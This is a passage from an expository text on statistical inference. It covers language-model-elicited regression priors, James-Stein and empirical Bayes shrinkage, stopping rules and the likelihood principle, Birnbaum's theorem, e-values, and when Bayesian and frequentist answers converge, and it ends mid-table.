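Zou and Liu's audit of November 2026 is the most thorough test of whether such priors improve an analysis. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for a prior mean and standard deviation for each coefficient in a regression, then fitted the regression to small samples, often of 20 observations.

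The models' errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between repeated draws from one model, between the two companies' models, and between different wordings of the prompt. When errors have a correlation of 0.95, the average of 20 draws has 0.95 + 0.05/20, or 95.25%, of the error variance of a single draw. Zou and Liu found that averaging 20 draws was no more accurate than using one. Treating the 20 draws as independent experts would therefore produce the kind of overconfident pool described earlier.

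Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to give the effect of a feature by itself, whereas a regression coefficient is its effect with the other features held fixed. For example, houses with more bedrooms cost more, largely because they are bigger. Among houses with the same floor area, an extra bedroom may add little to the price. On one set of Californian housing data, removing this common component of the error reduced the correlation between different models' errors from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78.

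To ensure that the models could not have memorised the data, Zou and Liu used 1,434 house sales recorded in New York City in May and June 2026, after the models were trained. With 20 sales, the language model's prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best ordinary prior centred on zero. The reduction was 2.2% with 50 sales and had disappeared by 100. On 18 further problems, chosen by a fixed rule, the prior reduced the error by 2% to 7% on six, made little difference on eight, and increased the error by 9% to 57% on four.

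This comparison is demanding because the ordinary prior was whichever of several turned out best. Two of the four harmful cases were artificial data sets with misleading descriptions, so the real risk is probably lower than four in 18. Most of the tests, including those 18, used only the smaller model. But the gains are modest and disappear quickly as data accumulate. When Zou and Liu hid the names of the features, the models gave prior means at or near zero, so any knowledge they contributed came from the names. On problems based on physical and economic formulas that the prompt didn't state, the smaller model got the signs right but the sizes wrong. The centre of such a prior is more useful than its stated uncertainty.

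### Stein's result

If a prior's mean may be good but its stated uncertainty is unreliable, it would be useful to estimate the prior's weight from the data. This is hardly possible with one parameter, because the ideal weight depends on the squared distance between the prior mean and the true value, and a single estimate gives little information about that distance. Data on several parameters give much better information about it.

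Suppose K trials each measure a different drug's effect. Let yᵢ be the result for drug i, let V be the known variance of each result, and let c be a common value chosen in advance. If the average squared distance of the true effects from c is D², the best common weight for c is V/(V + D²). D² is unknown, but the results vary around c partly because the effects differ and partly by chance, so the average of (yᵢ − c)² estimates V + D². Let S be the sum of these squares. The James-Stein estimate, which Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961, is

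yᵢ − [(K − 2)V/S] × (yᵢ − c)

It pulls every result towards c, strongly if the results lie close to c and weakly if they are scattered. Its expected total squared error is

KV − (K − 2)²V² × E(1/S)

where E(1/S) is the average of 1/S over repeated samples. Using each drug's own result has a total error of KV. The subtracted term is positive whatever the true effects are, so with three or more drugs the James-Stein estimate always has the lower total. In Wald's terms, the plain results are inadmissible, as Stein had already proved in 1956. For one or two drugs they are admissible.

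If ten drugs are tested and each result has a variance of 1, the plain results have an average total squared error of 10. The James-Stein estimate reduces this to 2 if every true effect equals c, the value it shrinks toward, and to 8.4 if the effects vary around c with a standard deviation of 2. In the second case, a normal prior with the correct standard deviation would give 8.0, so estimating the standard deviation from the data gives four fifths of the benefit of knowing it. If the standard deviation is 20, the James-Stein total is 9.98.

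Statisticians found this startling because the theorem doesn't require the ten quantities to be related. They could include a drug's effect, the price of a house and the length of a river. In practice, the gain is negligible unless the true values lie reasonably close to c, which usually requires a sensible choice of c or a set of related quantities. The guarantee also covers only the total error, so one drug whose effect is far from c may get a worse estimate while the other nine get better ones.

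A classical statistician can justify the estimator without appealing to belief, because its total error is lower for every possible set of true effects. A Bayesian can interpret it as using a normal prior whose variance is estimated from the data. Zou and Liu replace c with coefficients suggested by a language model. In a regression with uncorrelated features and at least five coefficients, their version does better than ordinary least squares whatever the true coefficients are. It is not guaranteed to do better than an ordinary prior centred on zero.

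On air quality data, the language model's prior increased the prediction error by 17.5% at 20 observations. Using the data to set the prior's weight reduced that increase to 4.3%. But on three problems where the model's suggestions were good, this method was 0.5% to 2.5% less accurate than using the model's own stated uncertainty.

### Many treatments at once

The same approach works for success rates. If the doctors test ten similar treatments on twelve patients each, including the treatment with nine successes, they can treat the ten values of θ as draws from a beta distribution with mean u and effective sample size m. The mean of the ten observed success rates estimates u. To estimate m, they can compare the variance of the ten counts with the variance that chance alone would produce, 12u(1 − u). The ratio of the first to the second should be about (m + 12)/(m + 1).

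The table shows two possible sets of results. Both have 70 successes in 120 patients, so u is 0.583 in each, and chance alone would give the counts a variance of 2.9.

| Successes out of 12 in the ten treatments | Variance of the counts | Estimated m | Estimate for the treatment with 9 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10 | 3.3 | 76 patients | 0.61 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 6.7 | 7.6 patients | 0.69 |

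In the first set, nearly all the variation could be chance, so the data suggest that the treatments are much alike, and the estimate moves most of the way from 0.75 towards the mean. In the second, the treatments clearly differ, so the estimate moves less. The size of each adjustment comes from the data, so nobody has to state an opinion about how much the treatments differ.

Estimating a prior from the data in this way is called empirical Bayes. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) describes how it can put a Bayesian at a disadvantage. A Bayesian who gives each treatment an independent prior learns nothing about one treatment from the other nine, so with a uniform prior the estimate for nine successes is 0.714 in both rows of the table. The empirical Bayesian, who is a frequentist in the paper's view, has a clear advantage when there are many treatments. The Bayesian can catch up with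 a hierarchical model, in which u and m are themselves unknown and have priors. The paper concludes that a rational prior is the one that makes the procedure perform best, and that it need not describe a view of the world. A Bayesian like Goldstein would reject that conclusion but could use the same hierarchical model, because the treatments seem exchangeable.

With enough past cases, the prior can be interpreted as a frequency, in a way Venn could have accepted. *Empirical Bayes for Large-scale Randomized Experiments* (2020) considers organisations that run many experiments to decide which product changes to launch. If the prior matches the true distribution of effects across experiments, then among all the changes with a 95% posterior probability of being an improvement, 95% are improvements. This supplies the figure missing from the example of the hundred candidate treatments. An exact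 match is hard to achieve because the analyst has to estimate the distribution, and assuming the wrong shape can make the posterior probabilities inaccurate.

The two versions differ most in their intervals. Empirical Bayes normally treats the estimated m as known, but ten treatments can't determine it that well. The first row of the table is compatible with a prior worth about three patients, with ten identical treatments, and with anything in between. A full hierarchical analysis averages over these possibilities, which generally makes its intervals wider, sometimes much wider. In Zou and Liu's regressions with 20 observations, 90% intervals from a simple empirical Bayes method contained between 59% and 83% of the true coefficients. Intervals from a more flexible version, which estimates a separate variance for each coefficient, contained at most 38%, although on real Californian housing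 data that version had the lowest average prediction error of all the priors from a single source.

Both versions can make the estimate for an exceptional treatment worse. If the first row's prior is taken as given, then by the accuracy condition it improves the estimate for a treatment whose θ is between 0.42 and 0.73. A treatment that works for 80% of patients, the kind doctors would most like to find, would get a less accurate estimate than its own twelve patients' data would give. A prior with heavier tails would reduce the problem. Doctors who know beforehand that one treatment works by a different mechanism shouldn't pool it with the rest.

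## Does it matter why the data collection stopped?

In the study of twelve patients, the doctors fixed the number of patients before they began. Suppose they had instead decided to stop as soon as three patients failed to do better, and the third failure happened to be the twelfth patient. The records could be identical, but the p-value would change. It would now be the probability of nine or more successes before the third failure, which requires at most two failures among the first eleven patients. If θ is 0.5, this probability is (1 + 11 + 55)/2048 = 67/2048, or 0.033, compared with a p-value of 0.073 under the original plan. With a one-sided 5% threshold, the doctors would reject the hypothesis of equal treatments under the new plan but not under the original one.

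A Bayesian with a fixed prior gets the same answer under both plans. If the study ends at the third failure, the last patient must be a failure, so only the order of the first eleven results can vary. There are 55 such orders, so the likelihood is 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³. This is a quarter of the original likelihood at every value of θ, and a constant factor cancels out of Bayes' theorem. Under the uniform prior, the probability that θ is below 0.5 is 0.046 for both plans.

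The two p-values are also posterior probabilities, each from a different prior. Suppose we pick twelve random numbers between 0 and 1 and count each one below 0.5 as a success. There are at least nine successes exactly when the ninth smallest number is below 0.5. The ninth smallest of twelve has a Beta(9, 4) distribution, so 0.073 is the probability that θ is below 0.5 under a Beta(9, 4) posterior. After nine successes and three failures, that posterior comes from a Beta(0, 1) prior. With eleven numbers, the ninth smallest has a Beta(9, 3) distribution, so the other p-value, 0.033, is the posterior probability that the Beta(0, 0) prior gave earlier. Both priors are improper. To a Bayesian, changing the plan has the same effect on the p-value as deleting one imaginary failure from the prior, although the plan is not evidence about how well the treatment works.

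### The likelihood principle

*The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) uses the same nine successes and three failures to introduce the likelihood principle. Under this principle, all the information an experiment provides about θ is in the likelihood function, and two results carry the same information about θ if their likelihood functions are proportional, so the reason for stopping doesn't affect what the data show about θ.

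One of their examples shows why this is attractive. A scientist brings a statistician 100 measurements whose average is 2 standard errors above zero, which is significant at the 5% level. The statistician asks what the scientist would have done if the result hadn't been significant, and the scientist says they would have taken another 100 measurements. A plan with two looks at the data needs a threshold of 2.18 standard errors at each look to keep the Type I error rate at 5%, so the result isn't significant after all. The scientist takes the extra measurements, and the average is now 2.2 standard errors above zero. But the statistician then learns that the scientist would have taken a third batch if a grant were renewed, so the result is significant only if the grant isn't renewed.

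The principle assumes that the model is right and that the decision to stop depends on θ only through the data. If the doctors stopped because they had heard the results of another trial, their reason for stopping would itself be evidence about θ.

Leonard Savage thought the idea that stopping rules are irrelevant was "a scandal" when he first heard it in 1952. He later said he had come to take Bayesian statistics seriously only through the likelihood principle.

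### Birnbaum's argument

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two premises that many classical statisticians accept.

The sufficiency principle lets a researcher ignore details whose probability doesn't depend on θ once the rest of the result is known. If a trial planned for twelve patients has nine successes, all 220 possible orders of successes and failures are equally probable whatever θ is, so the order adds no evidence about θ.

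The conditionality principle applies when an experiment is chosen at random. Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin to choose between a precise instrument and a crude one, and the precise one is chosen. Under the principle, the evidence is the same as if the laboratory had never considered the crude one. Few people would want the stated precision of a measurement to be an average over the instrument that made it and one that was not used.

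Now suppose the doctors toss a coin to choose their plan. If it lands heads, they treat twelve patients, and if it lands tails, they stop at the third failure. The probability of heads followed by nine successes and three failures is ½ × 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³. The probability of tails followed by the same counts is ½ × 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³. Given that one of these two results occurred, the probability that the coin landed heads is 220/275, or 0.8, whatever θ is. The sufficiency principle then implies that the two results are equal evidence about θ. The conditionality principle implies that each is the same evidence as it would have been if the doctors had chosen that plan without a coin. So nine successes and three failures are the same evidence under either plan. The same argument shows that any two results with proportional likelihoods are the same evidence about θ, which is the likelihood principle.

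If the argument is sound, a p-value can't measure evidence, because two results that provide equal evidence can have different p-values. Birnbaum was unhappy with this conclusion. He continued to favour methods with known error rates and later called his result "the monster of the likelihood axiom".

### Is the proof sound?

Statisticians argued about Birnbaum's proof for decades without finding a specific flaw, according to *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024). In *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?* (2013), Evans identified a hidden assumption. Birnbaum's conclusion links two results through a chain of others, but a relation that holds at each step need not hold between the two ends. For example, 2 and 6 have a common factor greater than 1, and so do 6 and 3, but 2 and 3 do not. Evans argues that someone can accept both of Birnbaum's principles without accepting every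 link made by chaining them together.

To support this, Evans constructs an experiment with four possible results and two features that an analyst could condition on. The probabilities of these features don't depend on θ, which has two possible values. Conditioning on the first feature gives an estimate that is right with probability 1/2 or 3/4, depending on the value of θ. Conditioning on the second gives 1/3 or 5/6. Applying the conditionality principle repeatedly would make the two analyses equal evidence, although a frequentist would regard their accuracy as different.

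This is a good objection to conditioning on any feature one likes, but it's less effective against Birnbaum. If one result provides exactly as much evidence as a second, and the second as much as a third, it is hard to see how the first and third could differ as evidence. And Birnbaum's proof conditions only on an explicit coin toss. In *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014), Evans accepts that neither Mayo's criticism nor an earlier paper he co-wrote completely disposes of the theorem.

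Deborah Mayo criticizes the argument in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013). She reads the conditionality principle as requiring error rates to be calculated from the experiment actually performed. In the coin-toss study, that gives a p-value of 0.073 after heads and 0.033 after tails. But the sufficiency step merges the two results, so their common p-value must be the average, 0.053. Nobody can report both the average and the separate p-value for the same result. Mayo concludes that a frequentist may accept both principles and still reject the likelihood principle.

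Gandenberger, in *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, replies that Birnbaum's principles only specify which results are equal evidence and don't require anyone to calculate a p-value, by averaging or otherwise. The two steps conflict only if evidence is measured by error rates, and whether it should be is the question at issue. *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (2017) similarly finds that Mayo's sufficiency principle differs from the usual one in a way that blocks the proof. Gandenberger seems to be right about the logic. Mayo has shown that a frequentist can use both principles as rules for calculation without reaching Birnbaum's conclusion, but she hasn't shown that the conclusion fails to follow from Birnbaum's assumptions.

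A frequentist can still reject a premise. The statistician John Kalbfleisch proposed in 1975 that sufficiency should not apply to an experiment chosen at random until one has conditioned on the choice. This blocks the step that merges heads and tails. Gandenberger therefore gives a proof without sufficiency. Its two premises are that conditionality holds for any random choice among experiments, and that a one-step experiment gives the same evidence as a two-step one if the probabilities of the results are the same. Suppose a spinner has four regions of unknown size, R1, R2, S1 and S2, but R1 and R2 are known to cover half of it together. One could spin it once, or toss a fair coin to choose a half and then spin a spinner with only that half's two regions, each doubled in size. Landing on R1 gives the same evidence about the sizes either way.

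The proof uses a larger experiment that can be split into two steps in two different ways. Nine successes in twelve are an ordinary result of the twelve-patient study under one split, and the "yes" result of a yes-or-no experiment under the other, where "yes" has probability 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³. A similar construction connects the study that stopped at the third failure to the same yes-or-no experiment, so the two results are equal evidence.

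Even so, Gandenberger warns against treating the proof as a refutation of classical statistics. The proof shows that error rates don't measure the evidence in a single result. But Neyman and Pearson wanted rules that rarely lead people into error, and the likelihood principle doesn't imply that such rules are undesirable.

### Sampling until the result is significant

Stopping rules have a large effect on how often a test rejects a true hypothesis. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and researchers run a two-sided test at the 5% level after each of several equal batches of measurements, stopping at the first significant result. With two looks at the data, they reject the true hypothesis of no effect about 8% of the time. With five looks, this rises to about 14%, and with twenty, to about 25%. If they keep testing indefinitely, they are certain to reject it eventually. Mayo quotes the statistician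 David Cox, who thought this example was enough to refute the likelihood principle.

A stopping rule can also bias estimates. Berger and Wolpert describe a study that stops after one patient if the treatment succeeds, and otherwise treats one more. If each patient has probability θ of success, the observed success rate is 1 with probability θ and ½ with probability θ(1 − θ), so its average is θ + ½θ(1 − θ). When θ is 0.5, the average is 0.625.

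A Bayesian with a flat prior can be misled just as easily. For normal measurements with a known standard deviation, the 95% credible interval is the sample average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, regardless of why sampling stopped. A researcher who samples until the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero will therefore always get an interval that excludes zero. If the true effect is zero, the interval's coverage is 0%, and the Bayesian is at least 97.5% sure that the effect has the same sign as the sample average.

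Berger and Wolpert reply that values near the sample average remain far more plausible than zero, unless zero was especially plausible to begin with. They add that a Bayesian who suspects the researcher had a reason to think the effect is zero should give zero some prior probability. This is reasonable advice, but it means a flat prior is a poor choice in the studies where people most want to know whether there is an effect.

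### What a proper prior guarantees

If the prior is proper, 95% credible intervals contain the true effect 95% of the time, averaged over the prior, under any rule that eventually stops data collection. This guarantee doesn't extend to a flat prior on an unlimited range, because a true effect can't be drawn from it. With a normal prior, a researcher who collects data for long enough can still get an interval that excludes zero when the true effect is exactly zero. This is consistent with 95% average coverage because the prior gives that single value no probability.

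If no effect at all is a serious possibility, it should have its own prior probability. The Bayesian then needs a Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, which multiplies the prior odds between the two. If the null hypothesis is θ = 0.5 and the alternative spreads θ uniformly from 0 to 1, the probability of nine successes in twelve is 220/4096 under the null and 1/13 under the alternative. The Bayes factor is 1.43 in favour of a difference, so even odds would become only 1.43 to 1. Stopping at the third failure gives the same factor, because both probabilities are a quarter as large.

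A simple null hypothesis fixes the probability of every result, as θ = 0.5 does. If such a hypothesis is true, the chance that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches k is at most 1/k, however often the researchers look. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give a short proof. Write P₀(x) and P₁(x) for the probabilities of the data x under the null and the alternative. For any stopping rule, the average Bayes factor when the null is true is

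Σ P₀(x) × P₁(x)/P₀(x) = Σ P₁(x) = 1

where the sum covers all the records with which the study could end. Now let the researchers stop when the factor reaches k, or when they run out of patients. A Bayes factor is never negative, so its average is at least k times the chance of reaching k. That chance can't be more than 1/k, or the average would exceed 1.

Rejecting the null when the Bayes factor reaches 20 therefore keeps the Type I error rate at or below 5%, even without a plan for when to stop collecting data. However, this rule requires more extreme data than the ordinary 5% test. In a study of twelve patients with the uniform alternative, the ordinary test rejects the null at ten successes, but ten successes give a Bayes factor of only 4.8, and it takes eleven to pass 20.

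### When nobody believes the prior

De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, point out that these guarantees are weaker with the default priors that most researchers use. They propose a bet to test whether someone believes the Jeffreys prior for θ. You win 11 cents if θ is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and lose a dollar if it is between 0.49 and 0.51. The Jeffreys prior makes the first event about ten times as probable as the second, so anyone who believed the prior should accept the bet. Most of the Bayesians they asked refused it, although all were willing to use this prior for testing.

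The reason for stopping matters because posterior odds are accurate only on average over the prior. De Heide and Grünwald simulated experiments on a fertiliser, using a default prior for the size of its effect. When they drew the true effects from that prior, the hypothesis favoured at posterior odds of 10 to 1 was true about ten times for each time it was false, with or without early stopping. They also ran simulations with the true effect fixed at 0.3 standard deviations, a value quite plausible under the prior. With samples of a fixed size, the posterior odds were slightly off. When sampling stopped as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1, or at 25 observations if they had not, the posterior odds in the studies that stopped early were considerably too high.

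Some default priors also depend on the stopping rule. The Jeffreys prior is computed from the Fisher information, which grows with the expected number of patients. If a study ends at the third failure, it is expected to include 3/(1 − θ) patients, and the prior is the improper Beta(½, 0) instead of the Beta(½, ½) used for a fixed number of patients. After nine successes and three failures, this changes the probability that θ is below 0.5 from 0.039 to 0.025. A Bayesian who follows Jeffreys's rule therefore violates the likelihood principle, much as a classical statistician does. If nobody recorded the stopping rule, the Bayesian may not know which prior to use.

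The 1/k bound also weakens when the null hypothesis covers many possibilities. Suppose two groups of patients receive different treatments, and the null is that both groups have the same unspecified success rate. The bound holds on average over the prior for that rate, but it can fail at particular rates. An important exception is the Bayesian version of Student's t test with the usual default prior for the unknown standard deviation. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that the bound holds for every standard deviation, provided the stopping rule doesn't depend on the units of measurement. Researchers can therefore stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20, but not when the sum of the squared measurements does.

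De Heide and Grünwald's results don't undermine the Bayesian case for somebody who has a prior they would bet on. But few published analyses use such a prior. For the rest, the claim that Bayesian methods can ignore the stopping rule is too strong.

### Betting against a hypothesis

The proof of the 1/k bound works for any quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Such a quantity is called an e-value and can be interpreted as the result of a bet.

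Suppose somebody starts with a dollar and bets against the hypothesis that θ = 0.5. Before each patient, they stake half of their money, at even odds, that the patient will do better on the new treatment. A success multiplies their money by 1.5 and a failure halves it. After nine successes and three failures, they have

1.5⁹ × 0.5³ = $4.81

in whatever order the results came. If θ really is 0.5, every bet is fair and no strategy makes money on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty. Reaching it is therefore a reason to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. With $4.81 the doctors can't reject it yet, but they may recruit more patients and continue from there. Four more successes in a row would bring the total to $24.33.

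The $4.81 is also the likelihood at θ = 0.75 divided by the likelihood at θ = 0.5. Staking half each time is the best strategy for somebody who expects θ to be 0.75, because at that value it makes the money grow fastest in the long run. If θ is 0.75, the doctors need about 24 patients on average to reach $20. If θ is only 0.55, the same strategy tends to lose money, and they will probably never reject the hypothesis. A bad guess about θ reduces the test's power but doesn't raise the Type I error rate.

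*Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) extends this to null hypotheses that cover many possibilities, such as equal success rates in two groups. It proves that useful e-values exist for completely general testing problems. The e-values that make money grow fastest are Bayes factors with priors chosen so that the Bayes factor's average is at most 1 under every possibility in the null. These priors can look quite different from the usual defaults, because they are chosen to control errors rather than to describe anyone's beliefs.

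The general guarantee covers optional continuation, which means that researchers may look at the result of one study, decide whether to run another, and multiply the two e-values, as a gambler would stake the winnings from one bet on the next. P-values can't be combined this way. Two p-values of 0.2 multiply to 0.04, but if the null hypothesis is true in both studies, a product of 0.04 or less occurs about 17% of the time. Being free to stop a study after any patient is a stronger property than optional continuation. The bet on θ = 0.5 has both properties, but not every e-value does.

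Bon and Robert (2024), in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, welcome optional continuation but object that a product of e-values is generally not a coherent Bayes factor. Suppose four of the first six patients do better, and then five of the next six. With the uniform alternative, the Bayes factors for the two batches are 0.61 and 1.52, and their product is 0.93, slightly in favour of no difference. The Bayes factor from all twelve patients is 1.43. It differs from the product because a Bayesian would use what the first six patients showed about θ to predict the next six, and the product leaves that information out. Both numbers keep the Type I error guarantee.

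Bon and Robert also note that e-values need more extreme data than p-values to reject a hypothesis. One divided by an e-value is a valid but cautious p-value. For the bet above it is 0.21, compared with 0.073 from the ordinary test. Doctors who will treat exactly twelve patients and then stop would give up a lot of power for the freedom to choose when to stop, which they won't use. The trade-off is better when other people will decide later whether to collect more data, as often happens in research.

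## Do the two traditions agree once there is enough data?

With twelve patients, the prior and even the reason for stopping the study can change the conclusion. For estimates and intervals, these differences usually shrink as data accumulate. But when the question is whether a parameter has one exact value, such as whether a treatment has no effect at all, a larger sample can make the two traditions disagree more.

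### How estimates converge

Suppose three quarters of the patients still do better on the new treatment, but the study is ten or a hundred times as large. The table compares the classical Wilson interval with credible intervals under the uniform prior and the sceptic's Beta(10, 10).

| Successes | Wilson 95% interval | 95% credible interval, uniform prior | 95% credible interval, sceptical prior | Gap between the posterior means |
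|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 12 | 0.47 to 0.91 | 0.46 to 0.91 | 0.42 to 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 90 in 120 | 0.67 to 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 900 in 1,200 | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.004 |

The Bernstein-von Mises theorem explains this. Write θ₀ for the true value, θ̂ for the value at which the likelihood is highest, and I for the Fisher information from one observation. As n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and variance 1/(n × I(θ₀)). "Approaches" means that the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of values shrinks to zero. The theorem has four main conditions:

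- the model is right, and the observations are independent draws from it;
- the model has a fixed, finite number of parameters, the likelihood changes smoothly with them, and the Fisher information isn't zero;
- with enough data, one can tell θ₀ apart from values that are not close to it;
- the prior density is continuous and positive at θ₀.

For the patients, 1/(n × I(θ₀)) is θ₀(1 − θ₀)/n, the square of the classical standard error. A 95% credible interval therefore also becomes a 95% confidence interval as n grows. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) uses the theorem in this way. The intervals agree because the logarithm of the likelihood is a sum of n terms and is almost a parabola near its peak. This makes the likelihood almost a normal curve, with a width proportional to 1/√n, and a smooth prior is nearly flat over such a narrow range.

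The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. Someone who started from Beta(500, 500) would still have a credible interval of 0.62 to 0.66 after 900 successes in 1,200 patients, a success rate of 0.75. Someone whose prior ruled out every θ above 0.7 would become nearly certain that θ was just below 0.7, and more patients would make them more certain of this wrong value. Convergence is also slower than the last column of the table suggests, because the intervals shrink too. The gap between the two posterior means falls from about 1.0 posterior standard deviations with 12 patients to 0.8 with 120 and 0.3 with 1,200.

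The two traditions converge faster under some priors than under others. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) cites a 1963 result by Welch and Peers for models with one parameter. For one-sided limits, the error in coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the Jeffreys prior, where n is the sample size, but generally only in proportion to 1/√n under other priors.

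### Very many parameters

Now suppose the doctors test 1,000 treatments on twelve patients each and want to know the average success rate. The true θ is 0.75 for every treatment, and 9,000 of the 12,000 patients do better. With an independent uniform prior on each θ, the posterior mean of the average is 0.714, and its 95% credible interval runs from 0.71 to 0.72, which is narrow but excludes the true value. The prior pulls every estimate slightly towards 0.5, and averaging doesn't remove an error that all the estimates share. Adding treatments doesn't help, because each one adds a new parameter as well as twelve patients. A hierarchical prior would largely solve this particular problem.

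An unknown curve, such as a distribution of unspecified shape, has in effect infinitely many parameters. *Frequentist properties of Bayesian inequality tests* (2016) explains why the theorem then fails in general. With finitely many parameters, a smooth prior is nearly flat over a small enough region, but in infinitely many dimensions no flat prior exists for it to approximate.

*Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2014) describes an example that the statistician David Freedman gave in 1999. The data are measurements of an infinite list of unknown numbers, each with a little noise, and each number has a normal prior. Freedman compared the variance of the squared distance between the true list and the posterior mean under the posterior with its variance over repeated samples. The two variances behaved differently as the noise shrank, even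 when the truth was smoother than the prior assumed, which should be a favourable case.

The posterior can even settle on the wrong answer. Joseph Doob proved that, under mild conditions, it closes in on the true parameter value, except possibly for values in a set to which the prior gives zero probability. With infinitely many parameters, that set may be too important to ignore, as *The semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem for models with symmetric error* (2015) points out. According to *The semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2010), Freedman showed in 1963 that a natural and seemingly innocuous prior could lead to this failure. Freedman and Persi Diaconis later found the same failure in an ordinary-looking problem, estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution whose shape is unknown.

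Even when a posterior closes in on the truth, its credible intervals may shrink too quickly to have correct coverage, as *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems from Stein's method* (2026) stresses. Much recent work therefore looks for particular quantities whose credible intervals keep their coverage in such models. *A semi-parametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem at rate n^(−3/2) for frequency estimation* (2026) proves this for the frequency of a repeating signal of unknown shape. In *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (2026), the posterior for a causal effect needs a correction first. In simulations the correction generally reduced bias and improved coverage, especially when the rest of the model was hard to estimate.

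In *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) analyse data from a police investigation of the 'Ndrangheta, a mafia-type organisation, around Milan. The police had identified some of its local branches and wanted to know whether a large one remained undiscovered. The unknown quantity is the probability of the most common category not yet seen, and the number of categories may be infinite. Existing confidence intervals for this probability are very wide because they allow for the worst possible distribution. Colombi and colleagues use a prior to concentrate on distributions that fit the data, which gives tighter upper limits, and they prove that under mild assumptions these limits still have valid coverage in large samples. However, nobody can be sure that one investigation has produced a large enough sample.

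### Wrong models

If the model is wrong, there may be no true θ. The posterior then concentrates around the value that brings the model's distribution closest to the real one, as measured by the average difference in log-probability. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) explains that the posterior is still approximately normal around this value, but its spread no longer matches the variation of the estimate over repeated samples.

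For example, suppose each of the clinics from earlier treats three patients who always respond alike, but the model assumes that patients are independent. A study of 1,200 patients then has as much information as one of 400 independent patients. The credible interval is too short by a factor of √3, and its coverage is 74% instead of 95%, however many clinics take part. If each clinic treated 100 such patients, coverage would be about 16% with very many clinics. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

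The intervals can also be too wide, as *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes. Suppose half the patients are of a type that always does better, the other half are of a type that does better half the time, and the doctors recruit exactly equal numbers of each. The total number who do better then varies less than a model with a single θ implies, and 95% intervals cover the true value 98% of the time.

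A confidence interval calculated from the same wrong model has the same faults. A classical statistician can repair it by measuring how much the results vary from clinic to clinic. A Bayesian can raise the likelihood to a power below 1, here 1/3, so that each patient counts as a third of a patient. When there are several parameters, a single power generally can't correct all of them, but other methods adjust the whole posterior. In this example, it would be better to include the clinics in the model.

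### One-sided tests

The two traditions can also agree on tests, if the question is about direction. Suppose a sample average x̄ is normally distributed around θ with standard error s, and the tested hypothesis is that θ is zero or less. The one-sided p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x̄/s. With a flat prior, the posterior for θ is normal with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, so the posterior probability that θ is zero or less equals the p-value at any sample size.

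Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, went further by considering every prior that is symmetric around zero with a single peak there. (This is Roger Berger, not the James Berger who defended default priors.) For normal measurements with a positive average, the p-value is the lowest posterior probability that any of these priors can give the hypothesis. An informative prior can give a noticeably higher one. If x̄ is 1.645 standard errors above zero, the p-value is 0.05, but a normal prior centred on zero and as precise as the data gives a probability of 0.12.

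In a large trial this difference mostly disappears. Suppose 635 of 1,200 patients do better. The one-sided p-value for θ = 0.5 is 0.023, and the posterior probability that θ is below 0.5 is 0.022 under both the uniform prior and the sceptical one. With nine successes in twelve, the p-value was 0.073, and the posterior probability was 0.046 under the uniform prior and 0.141 under the sceptical one.

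### Testing an exact value

Now suppose a Bayesian gives half the prior probability to the treatments being exactly equal (θ = 0.5) and spreads the other half uniformly from 0 to 1. After the same 635 successes, the Bayes factor is 3.6 in favour of equality, so the probability that the treatments are equal rises from 50% to 78%. But the two-sided p-value is 0.046, so a classical test rejects equality at the 5% level.

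The calculation is easiest for the mean of a normal distribution. Suppose n measurements come from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1. The null hypothesis is that θ is exactly 0. Under the alternative, θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The test statistic is z = √n × x̄, where x̄ is the sample mean.

Under the null, x̄ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Under the alternative, the variation in θ is added to the sampling error, so x̄ has variance 1 + 1/n. The two densities at the observed x̄ are

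under the null: √(n/2π) × exp(−nx̄²/2)

under the alternative: √(n/(2π(n + 1))) × exp(−nx̄²/(2(n + 1)))

Dividing the first by the second, and writing z² for nx̄², gives the Bayes factor in favour of zero:

BF = √(n + 1) × exp(−(z²/2) × n/(n + 1))

If z stays at 1.96, the exponential factor hardly changes once n is large, but √(n + 1) keeps growing.

| n | Sample average if z = 1.96 | Two-sided p-value | Bayes factor in favour of zero | Probability of zero, from even odds | z needed for a Bayes factor of 1 |
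|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 37% | 1.62 |
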